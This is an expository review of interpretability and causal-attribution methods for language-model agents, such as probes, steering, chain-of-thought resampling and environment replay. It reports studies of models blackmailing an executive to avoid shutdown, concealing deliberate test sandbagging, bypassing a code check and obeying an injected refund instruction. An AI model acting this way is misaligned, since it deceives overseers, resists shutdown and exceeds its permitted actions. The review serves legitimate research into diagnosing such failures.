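Probes could still read the intermediate result at the fifth step with near-perfect accuracy, even though the previous finding suggests it was gone by then. A further test showed that the model could still use it. Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from reading the opening marker, the closing marker and all six internal steps, which reduced accuracy to 3.8%. They then unblocked one position at a time.

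| Position | Flips to the donor's answer after a swap | Accuracy when only this position is readable |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | 0% | 28% |

When the model could read only the fifth step, it was right 47% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The swap at that step probably had so little effect because the model could still use the original result from earlier steps. This is the backup problem again, with the copies spread over time. Swapping several steps at once would test that explanation.

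The opening marker shows the opposite pattern. Swapping it has a very large total effect because the model computes all the later steps from it. But its direct effect on the answer is almost zero, as the 4.9% shows.

An early value can also stop affecting the answer because the task discards it. In arithmetic modulo 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders, so many different intermediate results lead to the same answer. On problems with four or more operations, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results from the model's internal steps. When they replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, no multiplication discarded anything, and the model's accuracy fell sharply.

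### Reading a late null result

A direction found at one step may not carry the same cause at a later step, so an edit that has no effect late in a run is weak evidence that the information never mattered. The network may already have used the information, as Liang and Pan's model seems to have done by the fifth step, or moved it somewhere the edit doesn't reach. Repeating the edit at earlier steps helps show whether the information mattered. Tracking how the hidden state changes after an early edit can then show where the information went.

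All of these systems are small and tightly controlled. The DRC in the 2024 study has 1.29 million parameters, the world models have about half a million, and Liang and Pan's default model has three layers. Their tasks also have known rules, so the researchers knew which moves, velocities or intermediate results to look for. In a large language-model agent, an experimenter often has to discover which variable matters before testing where it is stored. The world-model studies also leave out the environment's response, since the network took no actions.

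## Reading and editing the internal activity of language-model agents

Activation patching copies activity between matching positions in two runs that must differ in one known way. For a single prediction, a researcher can write the two inputs by hand, such as two sentences that differ in one name. Two runs of an agent match only until the agent acts differently in one of them. After that, the agent sees different pages or tool outputs in each run, and the 500th word of one prompt has no counterpart in the other. This problem did not arise for the world models in the hidden-state experiments because they took no actions.

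### Why paired runs come apart

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried to build matched pairs for a web agent. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, work on live websites for up to ten steps per task. Each prompt contained the task, a summary of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions from which the model was supposed to choose. Of the 2,071 actions it took over 300 episodes, 32.6% involved page elements that weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have.

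To get a pair, the researchers took a step where the agent had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list and ran the agent again. They hoped the second run would invent an element, which would give them a success and a failure that were otherwise alike. That happened in only 38% of pairs. One step later, the two runs chose the same element in 28.1% of pairs, and the word overlap between the pages they had reached was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Copying activity between them at that point would change the page, the history and the options all at once. (The study gives no figure for two untouched runs of the same task, so some of this divergence may be ordinary variation.)

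Researchers can instead stay within one step and scramble part of the prompt's internal representation with noise. When they scrambled the action list, the effect depended on what the agent had done earlier. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value, so it could recover it from its action history. This is the backup problem from the corridor, made harder because the backup exists only in some steps.

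In steps where the model invented a "Search" element, scrambling the action list cut the average probability of "Search" to 0.33, while scrambling the task description left it at 0.67. Restoring the original activity at layer 27 recovered 0.36. This doesn't show where the information came from, because layer 27 is the last of the model's 28 layers, and restoring activity right before the output tends to restore the output whatever the source. So the action list matters, but the experiment doesn't show which of its properties led the model to invent the element.

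### Predicting and correcting an invented action

A probe can give a warning without any matched pair. Aghzal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict whether it would invent an element. On new episodes the best probe had an AUC of 0.80, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen invented action above a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time. The probe may be detecting a decision the model has already made, or just a page on which the model is likely to make a mistake. A comparison with a classifier that saw only the prompt text would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

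The researchers then tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activity as it runs. They took the direction from a probe and pushed towards "valid". Steering worked best at a later position, where the model starts to write the element's identifier. There it turned 85% of invented actions into valid ones and broke 7% of valid actions. At the end of the prompt, where the early warning came from, the best setting fixed only 41.5% and broke 10.8%.

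These results come from a small test. The published percentages are all consistent with a sample of 41 invented actions, in which case 85% would be 35 of them. Doubling the strength of the best edit fixed no invented actions and broke 97% of valid ones. The study reports no control that uses a random direction of the same strength. An action counts as "fixed" if it appears on the list, whether or not it helped the agent finish the task.

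The direction depended partly on the prompt's format. When the same actions appeared as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, the fix rate fell to 58%, and the direction still broke 7% of valid actions. Attempts to find the responsible parts of the network did much worse. The best of dozens of combinations, which strengthened all the attention heads in one layer and weakened other components in three layers, fixed 8.9%.

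### Accurate probes that point the wrong way

Researchers can keep two runs matched by saving a prompt, changing a single fact in it and measuring only the next output. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Their agent manages a few files and must archive the unlocked log files without touching the locked ones. Background events sometimes toggle a file's lock, and the agent is told which file changed but not whether it is now locked.

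The researchers tested each model on 120 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed in one word, which marked a file as locked or unlocked. The researchers asked the model whether the file was locked and copied activity from the "locked" run into the "unlocked" one. As in the world-model tests, they scored recovery from 0, if the copied activity had no effect, to 1, if it reproduced the whole difference between the two outputs.

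In Qwen3-8B, a probe at the last word of the question distinguished locked from unlocked with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 in the later layers, but patching only along the probe's direction recovered at most 0.02 of the difference. Subtracting the average "unlocked" activity from the average "locked" activity gave a direction that decoded slightly worse but recovered most of the difference, while random directions recovered none of it.

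Suppose two of the model's internal numbers both track the lock, but later layers use only the second. If the first is less noisy, an accurate probe will rely mostly on it, and editing along the probe's direction will mainly change a number that later layers don't use. So a null result from steering along a probe may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong direction, and it's worth trying a difference of averages before giving up.

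Even a direction that controls the model's answer about the lock may not control its next command. Mouseli and Moayedi added either the question or a prompt for the next command to the end of identical histories. At layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, patching the history after the changed word recovered 0.57 of the effect on the command but practically none of the effect on the answer, which depended mostly on activity at the words of the question. In a related test at the last word of the prompt, the directions that controlled the answer recovered at most 0.02 of the effect on the command. At least in these two models, asking an agent what it believes is therefore a poor substitute for testing what its action depends on.

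### The belief-action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how far an agent's actions depart from its own information. In the experiment, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid. The model saw the whole grid at every step but none of its earlier moves.

Probes gave an estimated belief, a probability for each possible state. A second model, fitted to the agent's choices, gave each state a value g. The gap is the value the agent gives up by not taking the best action under that belief:

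gap = max over a of E[g(state after a)] − E[g(state after the chosen action)]

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, so reasoning apparently brought actions closer to the estimated preferences. The decoded beliefs became less precise, with the probes' accuracy for the agent's exact location in new states falling from 34.8% to 13.1%. But the gap is hard to interpret because the value model used to compute it was weak. It predicted only 29.2% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among the four moves.

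The intervention experiments are easier to interpret. The researchers stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move, which showed how strongly it preferred one move over the others. A readout of the model's internal activity over the last 12 words or word-pieces of reasoning predicted the strength of this preference with a rank correlation of 0.771. A baseline given the length of the reasoning reached 0.644, and one given only the position reached 0.371. Much of the signal was therefore available without looking inside the model.

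They then edited the same 12 positions to try to change the move:

| Edit | Changed the move to the intended one |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the intended move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Swap in a few dimensions from another run | 0% |
| Swap in all the activity at the 12 positions | 20.8% |

The targeted direction did no better than the random one. Okcu and colleagues warn that this shows only that these edits don't reliably control the action, not that the information is causally unused. They also had no positive control, meaning a direction known to work in this model. The result is also hard to interpret because the readout predicted how decided the model was, while the edits were meant to change *which* move it chose, and a signal for certainty need not distinguish left from right. In addition, the model could still draw on nearly all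 of its reasoning, since the edits changed only the last 12 word-pieces and the median length was 1,480.

Changing the text worked much better than editing the activations. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move, the model switched in every case where its probability for the move it eventually made was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. This shows that the model's written reasoning affects its choice of move, but the comparison with the activation edits is uneven because the added sentence practically gives the model the answer.

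A practical test of any such reading is whether it helps someone predict the effect of changing the input. Anthropic reported in 2026 that activation-reading tools did not improve predictions of how prompt-edit experiments would turn out.

### Using corrections to find the computation

A supervisor's correction of an agent marks a moment when something inside the model went wrong, and *Human Interventions as Labels* uses these moments to decide where to look. In its experiments, the agent sees a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and three items, and must either act or ask a question. The failure is asking when only one item fits. Each request has a clear version and an ambiguous version, which have identical wording and differ only in the items. These pairs provide the matched prompts that were unavailable in the web study.

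The labels came from a fixed rule with access to the right item, not from real human corrections. Human annotators who judged cases without seeing the rule's labels agreed with them closely. The study therefore tests whether corrections of this kind can locate a computation. Logs of real supervisors' corrections, with their delays and mistakes, would be a harder test.

The researchers trained a probe to tell needless questions from direct actions, then moved the model's activity along the probe's direction at the last position of the prompt. They tried two edit sizes. For example, if the activity's average value along that direction is 0 when the model asks and 10 when it acts, the smaller edit sets the value to 10 and the larger edit sets it to 20. They chose the layer and edit size on training episodes, then tested them once on new episodes.

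| Model | Questions turned into actions, larger edit | Smaller edit | Random direction, smaller edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 20% | 0 of 74 |
| gemma-2-2b | 83% | 12% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 20% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 16% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 75% | 0 of 24 |

The 72% to 100% is not directly comparable with the random-direction results, because the researchers tested random directions only with the smaller edit. Asking and acting have nearly the same average along a random direction, so that edit hardly changes the activity. The fair comparison is between the last two columns, which show a clear effect, though a modest one outside Phi-4.

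A stronger control used a "style" direction, derived by instructing the model either always or never to ask. With the smaller edit, this direction turned all 76 of gemma's needless questions into actions, while the direction learned from corrections turned 9. For gemma, the corrections identified a place where the decision could be changed, but not the best direction for changing it.

The researchers also probed each model for its belief about whether the request was ambiguous. In four of the five models, the probe gave nearly the same reading whether the model asked needlessly or acted, so these models seemed to represent the request as clear and ask anyway. To test whether the belief affected the asking, the researchers pushed it towards "clear" in two of those models. This removed at most 1 of 74 questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma, though Mouseli and Moayedi's result leaves open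 whether a different belief direction would have worked. The fifth model, Phi-4, did show greater internal uncertainty when it asked needlessly. Models that make the same visible mistake could therefore need different repairs.

In Qwen, the researchers then applied the edit only when one probe indicated a clear request and the other indicated that the model was about to ask. In three tests of 200 new episodes each, total failures fell from 91 to 24, 86 to 17 and 95 to 16. Telling the model in its prompt not to ask unnecessary questions slightly increased failures in each test. With the edit, however, the model acted without asking on about three more ambiguous requests per test.

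### The next candidate and the final answer

All these edits targeted the next action. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* gives the clearest contrast between a short and a long horizon. It tested a swap at layer 20 in 397 cases while Qwen3.5-4B worked through puzzles, and compared it with three controls. The swap changed the next candidate the model mentioned but hardly ever its final answer.

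| Activity swapped in | Next mention became the other candidate |
|---|---|
| From just before the other candidate | 70.0% |
| From a random position in the same run | 8.6% |
| Noise of matched size | 0.3% |
| None | 0% |

The controls show that the effect depended on which candidate the borrowed activity belonged to, not on the size of the disturbance. The final answer changed 0.5% of the time with the swap and 0.3% without it, which would be two cases and one case, respectively.

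The experiment was exploratory. The researchers ran it after a planned steering test failed its own check because steering at the point of the final answer changed none of 400 answers. They set no threshold in advance for what would count as no effect on the answer, so they don't conclude that the answer is insensitive to the swapped activity. The effect is probably small partly because the puzzle stays in the prompt. The model gets 98.7% of these puzzles right, so after naming the wrong candidate it can presumably work out the answer again, much as the Sokoban network recovered from an imposed plan.

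Probe results on the same puzzles fit this account. When the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one, a probe identified the upcoming candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. But with Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming candidate. The task, model and type of probe all differed, so it isn't known which difference was responsible.

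### When earlier reasoning stops mattering

After a coding agent has reasoned out a plan and written the code, it may continue with both the reasoning and the code available. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether the reasoning still matters once the code is written, using an agent that ran on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The patching experiment used a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, which read the agent's history but took no actions. For 47 points from 8 tasks, the researchers deleted the earlier reasoning and then restored the original activity at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time. On a scale where 0 means none and 1 means all, this undid 0.047 of the change in next-word probabilities at layer 4, 0.459 at layer 20 and 0.978 at layer 31.

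Deleting the reasoning changed the second model's predictions, but the rising curve gives little evidence about which layers carry the reasoning's influence. Restoring layer 32, the last one, gives a repair of exactly 1 by construction, and the repair from restoring layers close to the output will tend towards 1. The experiment also does not show that the acting agent used the reasoning in the same way.

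The tests on the agent itself are more direct. From one saved point in an office task, the agent scored 0.872 with either all its reasoning or only the latest piece, 0.760 without the latest piece, and 0.675 with no reasoning. After it had written the relevant code to disk, it scored 0.759 with or without its reasoning, which suggests that it now relied on the code instead.

However, the agent produced about two and a half times as much new reasoning after the researchers cleared the old reasoning, so the deletion changed what the agent did next even though the final score didn't reflect it. The scores are also noisy. Deleting all the reasoning gave a score of 0.675 in this experiment and 0.815 in another with the same starting score of 0.872. That difference is larger than the effect of deleting the latest piece.

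Hiding an error message gave a clearer result. The agent went straight to editing the code in all 9 runs with the message visible, but in all 9 runs with it hidden, the agent ran another command and got the same error again. It took one extra step to recover the missing information from its environment.

Wang and colleagues also compared 265 points across 31 tasks. The agent later re-derived something, reasoned further or replanned 67.3% of the time when some intermediate conclusion existed only in its reasoning, compared with 36.2% when its conclusions were already in code, files or outputs. Within the same task, the difference was 19.8 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 1 to 37. This comparison is observational, and the difference may arise partly because agents leave conclusions unwritten at harder moments.

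Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment with a file agent separates the effect of keeping old reasoning from the effect of reasoning afresh. The full record of events stayed in the agent's prompt, so it could always work out again which files were locked. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the lock rule. Fresh reasoning at each step brought the figure to about 2%, and also keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by only half a percentage point. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning helped more, cutting the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

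Notes can also keep influencing an agent after they become wrong. The researchers found 75 points where an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, then added an event that locked the file. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when the note was in its prompt and in 10 when it wasn't. A test that removed the note before the file was locked would have made the note look helpful.

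Fresh reasoning influenced the action more than the history did. In 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file after reasoning for itself. When given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, switching the history changed whether it moved the file in at most two pairs. Editing only the reasoning's statements about the lock changed the move in one pair, so the model seems to follow the plan its reasoning reaches more than the facts stated in that reasoning. The model might never have written the transplanted reasoning in that situation, a weakness that resampling its own reasoning largely avoids.

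## Resampling a model's reasoning from a chosen sentence

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. It samples each word from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and everything it has written so far, so every sentence affects all the later ones. The text is therefore a state that the model carries forward, much like a recurrent network's hidden state. An experimenter can stop the text at any sentence and have the model continue from there repeatedly. The continuations differ, so this produces a distribution of answers.

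### Replacing one sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard version of this experiment. It measures the effect of a sentence S by cutting the text just before S and sampling 100 continuations, each of which starts with some replacement sentence T. It then puts S back and samples 100 continuations from just after it. If the two sets of final answers differ, S affected the answer.

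Many of the replacements repeat S in other words, which would hide its effect. The researchers therefore convert each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and keep a replacement only if its similarity to S is below 0.8, the median in their data. The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

importance(S) = Σ p(a | S replaced) × log [p(a | S replaced) / p(a | S kept)]

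The sum runs over the possible final answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. It measures a total effect because the model regenerates everything after S.

An older method interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues also tested this method by adding "Therefore, the final answer is" 100 times after each sentence, in separate runs. Forced-answer importance is the divergence between the forced answers just before a sentence and those just after it. The outcome horizon is almost zero because the model cannot reason further before answering.

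The two measures can rank the same sentences in opposite orders. Suppose a model plans to convert a number to decimal and then does the conversion:

| Point in the text | Correct if forced to answer now | Correct if left to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 5% | 40% |
| After the plan | 5% | 90% |
| After the calculation | 95% | 95% |

If there are only two possible answers, the plan has a forced-answer importance of 0 and the calculation has one of 2.65. With full continuations, and counting every replacement as different, the plan scores 0.75 and the calculation scores 0.02. The calculation scores low because a model that has made the plan will nearly always do the calculation anyway.

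Something similar happened when the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its 13th sentence, where it set out to convert the number to decimal. The chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply, but forcing the model to answer early didn't reveal this rise. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) still uses forced answers. It scores reasoning by cutting it off at every point, forcing an answer, and averaging how far the result differs from the answer after the full text. A plan adds little to that score until the model starts to carry it out.

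### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason like DeepSeek R1. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so resampling 100 times from each sentence takes nearly 290,000 continuations. Another language model labelled each sentence's function.

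Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those where the model backtracked, had higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. With forced answers, calculations ranked highest. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

The researchers also measured how much one sentence changes the chance of a particular later sentence. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, a plan to count the 4s raised the chance that the model would start counting them by 39 percentage points. A remark that a result seemed large raised the chance of each of five later checks by 25 to 32 points. The calculation that produced the result raised the chance of the same checks by 16 to 28 points, so calculations can influence later reasoning too.

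A larger test supports the finding about uncertainty more clearly than the one about calculation. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the advantage of each step, roughly a paragraph of text. They defined advantage as the change in the probability that the model ends with its original answer. They sampled 50 continuations per step and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, only about 2% of steps qualified with reasoning mode off, and even fewer with it on. In correct responses with reasoning on, both calculations and expressions of uncertainty were among the steps most often found consequential. A smaller model probably makes more arithmetic mistakes, which would make the results of its calculations less certain in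 advance.

The wording of a reasoning step is a poor guide to whether it matters. In one geometry problem, a remark that the model might have made an error in the problem setup had no effect. A similar remark later, about the position of a point, raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues prefer advantage to KL divergence because advantage shows whether a step moved the model towards or away from its answer. KL divergence can also rise because probability shifts among irrelevant answers. But a step that the model always takes has an advantage of zero even if the answer depends on it, like the left turn at the fork once the agent always goes left.

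### When a removed idea comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't stop the model from making the same point later. Suppose a model blackmails someone in 90% of continuations that contain a certain plan and 10% of those that never contain it. If the experimenter deletes the plan but the model returns to it 80% of the time, the blackmail rate falls only to 74%. A single deletion therefore suggests an effect of 16 percentage points, although the rates with and without the plan differ by 80.

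Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this by removing an idea repeatedly. They resample from the original sentence and search the new text for the closest match to that sentence. If the match is similar enough, they cut the text there and resample again, repeating until no close match appears. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it lasts. Their measure of the sentence's effect, counterfactual++ importance, compares the outcomes of continuations that keep the sentence with the outcomes of those in which its content never returns.

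A weakness of the measure is that whether an idea returns depends partly on where the run is heading. A run that is heading toward a polite appeal is unlikely to restate a blackmail plan. Runs without the plan would therefore contain less blackmail even if the original sentence had no influence. This probably inflates the scores for plans.

### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied resampling to a scenario adapted from earlier safety research. In it, a model called Alex reads a company's emails and learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm. From each of four open reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail, then sampled 100 continuations for each sentence.

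Sentences that stated a wish to survive, such as "My primary goal is survival," were the easiest kind to remove. They lasted about one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Plans to threaten Kyle scored higher. Removing each sentence only once had made all the categories look about equally important.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the survival sentences mostly rationalise the blackmail after the fact. The selection problem is less worrying here, since it would normally create an apparent effect rather than hide a real one. But the emails about the shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout, so a model could still respond to the threat without writing anything about survival. The researchers call the result a null finding and don't treat it as definitive evidence about self-preservation.

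The prompt told the model to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating such incidents, reports that removing an instruction like this in a related experiment cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%. Resampling sentences can't reveal that effect, because every continuation is generated with the instruction in the prompt.

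### Inserted sentences, written and sampled

Researchers often test a model's reasoning by inserting a sentence they wrote. Macar and colleagues compared this with sampling many next sentences from the model and choosing one that expressed the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. They also tried sentences from other models and from other runs of the same model.

In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, borrowed and handwritten sentences mostly had effects near zero. Sampled sentences had larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The table shows how often the model continued without reacting to the inserted sentence.

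| Source of inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In maths, the model ignored sampled sentences most often, so their advantage doesn't hold everywhere. The sampled sentences may also have worked partly because they were more specific. For example, "However, that's speculative" refers to the thought just before it, while "But I'm not sure" could go anywhere. Still, a handwritten sentence may have no effect because it doesn't fit the text, even if the idea it expresses matters a great deal.

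### Confusion or intent

These methods matter most when a model has done something alarming. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers over-interpret apparent misalignment when they run too few causal interventions. *Why did my model do that* (Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz) gives the example of a coding agent that puts a bug in the code that monitors it. The agent might be scheming or confused, and the two call for different responses.

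The researchers first called this kind of investigation model incrimination and later model forensics. The conference paper *Model Incrimination* (2026) uses six environments in which models act over several steps. The researchers look for possible explanations in the chain of thought, then test them by changing the environment.

In one environment from this work, DeepSeek R1 took an easy maths test and found a note from an earlier copy of itself. According to the note, the copy made the test too easy on purpose, so that nobody could properly assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. When the researchers asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious, it said no in 46.9% of runs.

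R1 might have thought that the note fell outside the question. To check, the researchers changed the note to say that the copy had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so that kind of confusion is an unlikely explanation.

In its reasoning, R1 often argued that it was the same model as the note's author and should act consistently with it. When the researchers changed the author to a whistleblowing employee, the deception rate fell to 7.4%. When they kept the original author but repeatedly rejected and resampled any sentence about the author's identity, the rate fell only to 33.0%. So the written argument seems to contribute to the deception, but the author's identity can influence R1 even when R1 doesn't write about it.

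Intent is harder to establish when the model hides nothing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which a check blocked Kimi K2 Thinking from saving its changes because of existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors as instructed. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, and when researchers asked it about the situation outside the task, it never said the errors should stay. These results suggest that the model preferred to do less work, rather than that it misunderstood.

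The researchers then let the model choose how broadly a reviewer would check its work. The model didn't choose the narrower review more often in runs where it had used a workaround, so there was no sign that it was trying to hide the workarounds. But it may have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice, and the researchers treat the result as weak evidence that it meant no harm.

For long runs, the post suggests resampling from different turns in a binary search to find the ones that caused the behaviour. If the agent has changed files, the experimenter must restore those as well. The search works best when the probability of the bad action rises only once. If it rises, falls and rises again, the search may find one cause and miss another.

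### Cost and the choice of unit

Resampling takes so much computation that Macar and colleagues recommend it for later analysis rather than live monitoring. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) propose a method that takes less computation. They delete one piece of text at a time and calculate how much each deletion lowers the probability that the model would write each later piece exactly as it did. For a chain with 150 pieces, counting the prompt, this takes about 150 passes through the model and doesn't require generating new text.

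This measures something different, because it holds the later text fixed. In the conversion example, deleting the plan might barely change the probability of the final answer, since the finished calculation would still be there. Bogdan and colleagues saw a similar gap when they blocked the model from reading each sentence in turn and measured the direct effect on later sentences. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, partly because of sampling noise. The correlation was 0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

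Results also depend on how the experimenter divides the text. If a model spreads a plan over three sentences, each may look unimportant because the model can recover the plan from the other two. Wei and colleagues let the user choose the pieces, which helps only if the user already has some idea of which parts of the text belong together.

Another problem is that the similarity test might discard the very replacements that matter for a calculation. "The answer is 19 bits" and "The answer is 20 bits" are almost the same sentence, so a general measure of similarity could treat them as equivalent. Calculations also tend to come out the same way when resampled, which leaves fewer different versions to compare. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten different versions, so the low scores for calculations are less certain than those for plans.

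### Causes that never appear in the text

A cause can influence a chain of thought without being mentioned in it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each question they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first few sentences of that reasoning and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with more and more of the reasoning included.

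The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the reasoning was pasted in, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider, so a search for one decisive sentence would have found little of its effect.

Du and colleagues found a different pattern when they gave a small model moral questions with a suggested answer. The model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time, often from the start. Only 15% of its responses contained any consequential steps, compared with 58% without the suggestion. Hints like those in the multiple-choice experiment usually don't change the answer, so they were probably weaker than these suggestions, and the reasoning would have had more effect on the answer.

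In both experiments, the researchers knew about the hidden influence and could remove it from the prompt. When the influence is unknown, resampling may show that no written step mattered much, but it can't identify what did.

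## Restoring an earlier state and running the agent again

An experimenter can return to an earlier point in a chain of thought just by cutting the text there. If an agent has edited files or issued refunds since that point, the experimenter also has to restore the environment as it was then.

Say an agent fails a 60-step task and its developer suspects step 20. The developer restores the files, databases and message history to how they were just before step 20, replaces the agent's action at that step, and lets the same agent continue to the end. The agent's choices are partly random, so the developer repeats this several times and records how often it succeeds. As a control, the developer also runs the agent from the same restored state without the change. The difference between the two success rates estimates the total effect of the change.

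Without the control, the developer could easily credit the change with a recovery that the agent would have made anyway. If the agent succeeds in 50% of runs with the change and 40% without it, the change adds only 10 percentage points. (Unlike training on forked environments, diagnosing a single failure can't rely on errors averaging out.)

### Redrawing the later steps

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five changes an experimenter can make at a restored step: have the model choose its action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to a different model from that step on. Shah bases attribution on the first because it adds nothing new to the run. If a failed run often succeeds when the model chooses again at step 20, its original choice there mattered.

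Rerunning the agent from an early step can make that step look more important than it is, because the agent also chooses again at every later step and all the later chance events happen afresh. Suppose a run has three steps, only the second affects the outcome, and the agent gets that step wrong 30% of the time. It got that step wrong in the run under study. Rerunning from the third step never helps, while rerunning from the second succeeds 70% of the time. Rerunning from the first also succeeds 70% of the time, because the agent gets another try at the second, so the first step looks as important as the second.

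Shah picks the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, which in this example is the second. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, because choosing again at a later step no longer rescues the run. In a customer-support example, a message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The rule should pick the decision, because issuing the refund only carries it out.

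The rule's result depends on the number of reruns. If the agent has a 5% chance of catching its mistake at a much later step, 20 reruns will usually leave that effect indistinguishable from zero, while 1,000 will detect it and move the point of commitment to the later step. The rule also finds the last opportunity to change the outcome, which may be far from where the problem started. If the agent obeys the hidden instruction every time, resampling its decision changes nothing, so only replacing the message would reveal the cause.

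Some failures need two steps to go wrong together. Shah simulated one, with figures that imply a 30% chance of error at each step. To divide the blame, Shah keeps some steps as they happened, redraws the others, and records the failure rate:

| Steps kept as they happened | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| One of the two | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The two steps together account for a rise of 0.91. Keeping the first step adds 0.21 if the second is still free to vary, and 0.70 if the second is already fixed. The Shapley value averages these to give 0.455, and the second step gets the same by symmetry. Shah's sampling method estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for a third step that didn't matter. Redrawing one step at a time would assign 0.91 to the first and 0.70 to the second, which add up to 1.61, far more than the total rise.

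In these tests, the arithmetic worked on simulated models with known causes, but Shah didn't validate the method on failures of real agents. Applying it to them is awkward because the Shapley calculation keeps some later actions fixed while redrawing earlier ones, so an agent might have to refund an order that it never looked up.

### A placebo for the repair

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with the redrawing problem by comparing two restarts from the same point. A model reads a failed run, chooses a step t and proposes one replacement action a′. The researchers restore the state before step t, carry out a′, and let the original agent continue k times. They then do the same with the agent's original action a_t. The score is

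repair(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t)

where Y_j is 1 if the j-th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. They call the second term a paired placebo. It includes everything a restart does by itself, such as giving the agent new luck at later steps. In the three-step example, changing the irrelevant first action gives 70% success, but so does its placebo, so the score is 0. With unlimited continuations, the score would equal the difference between two Q-values, one for the replacement and one for the original action.

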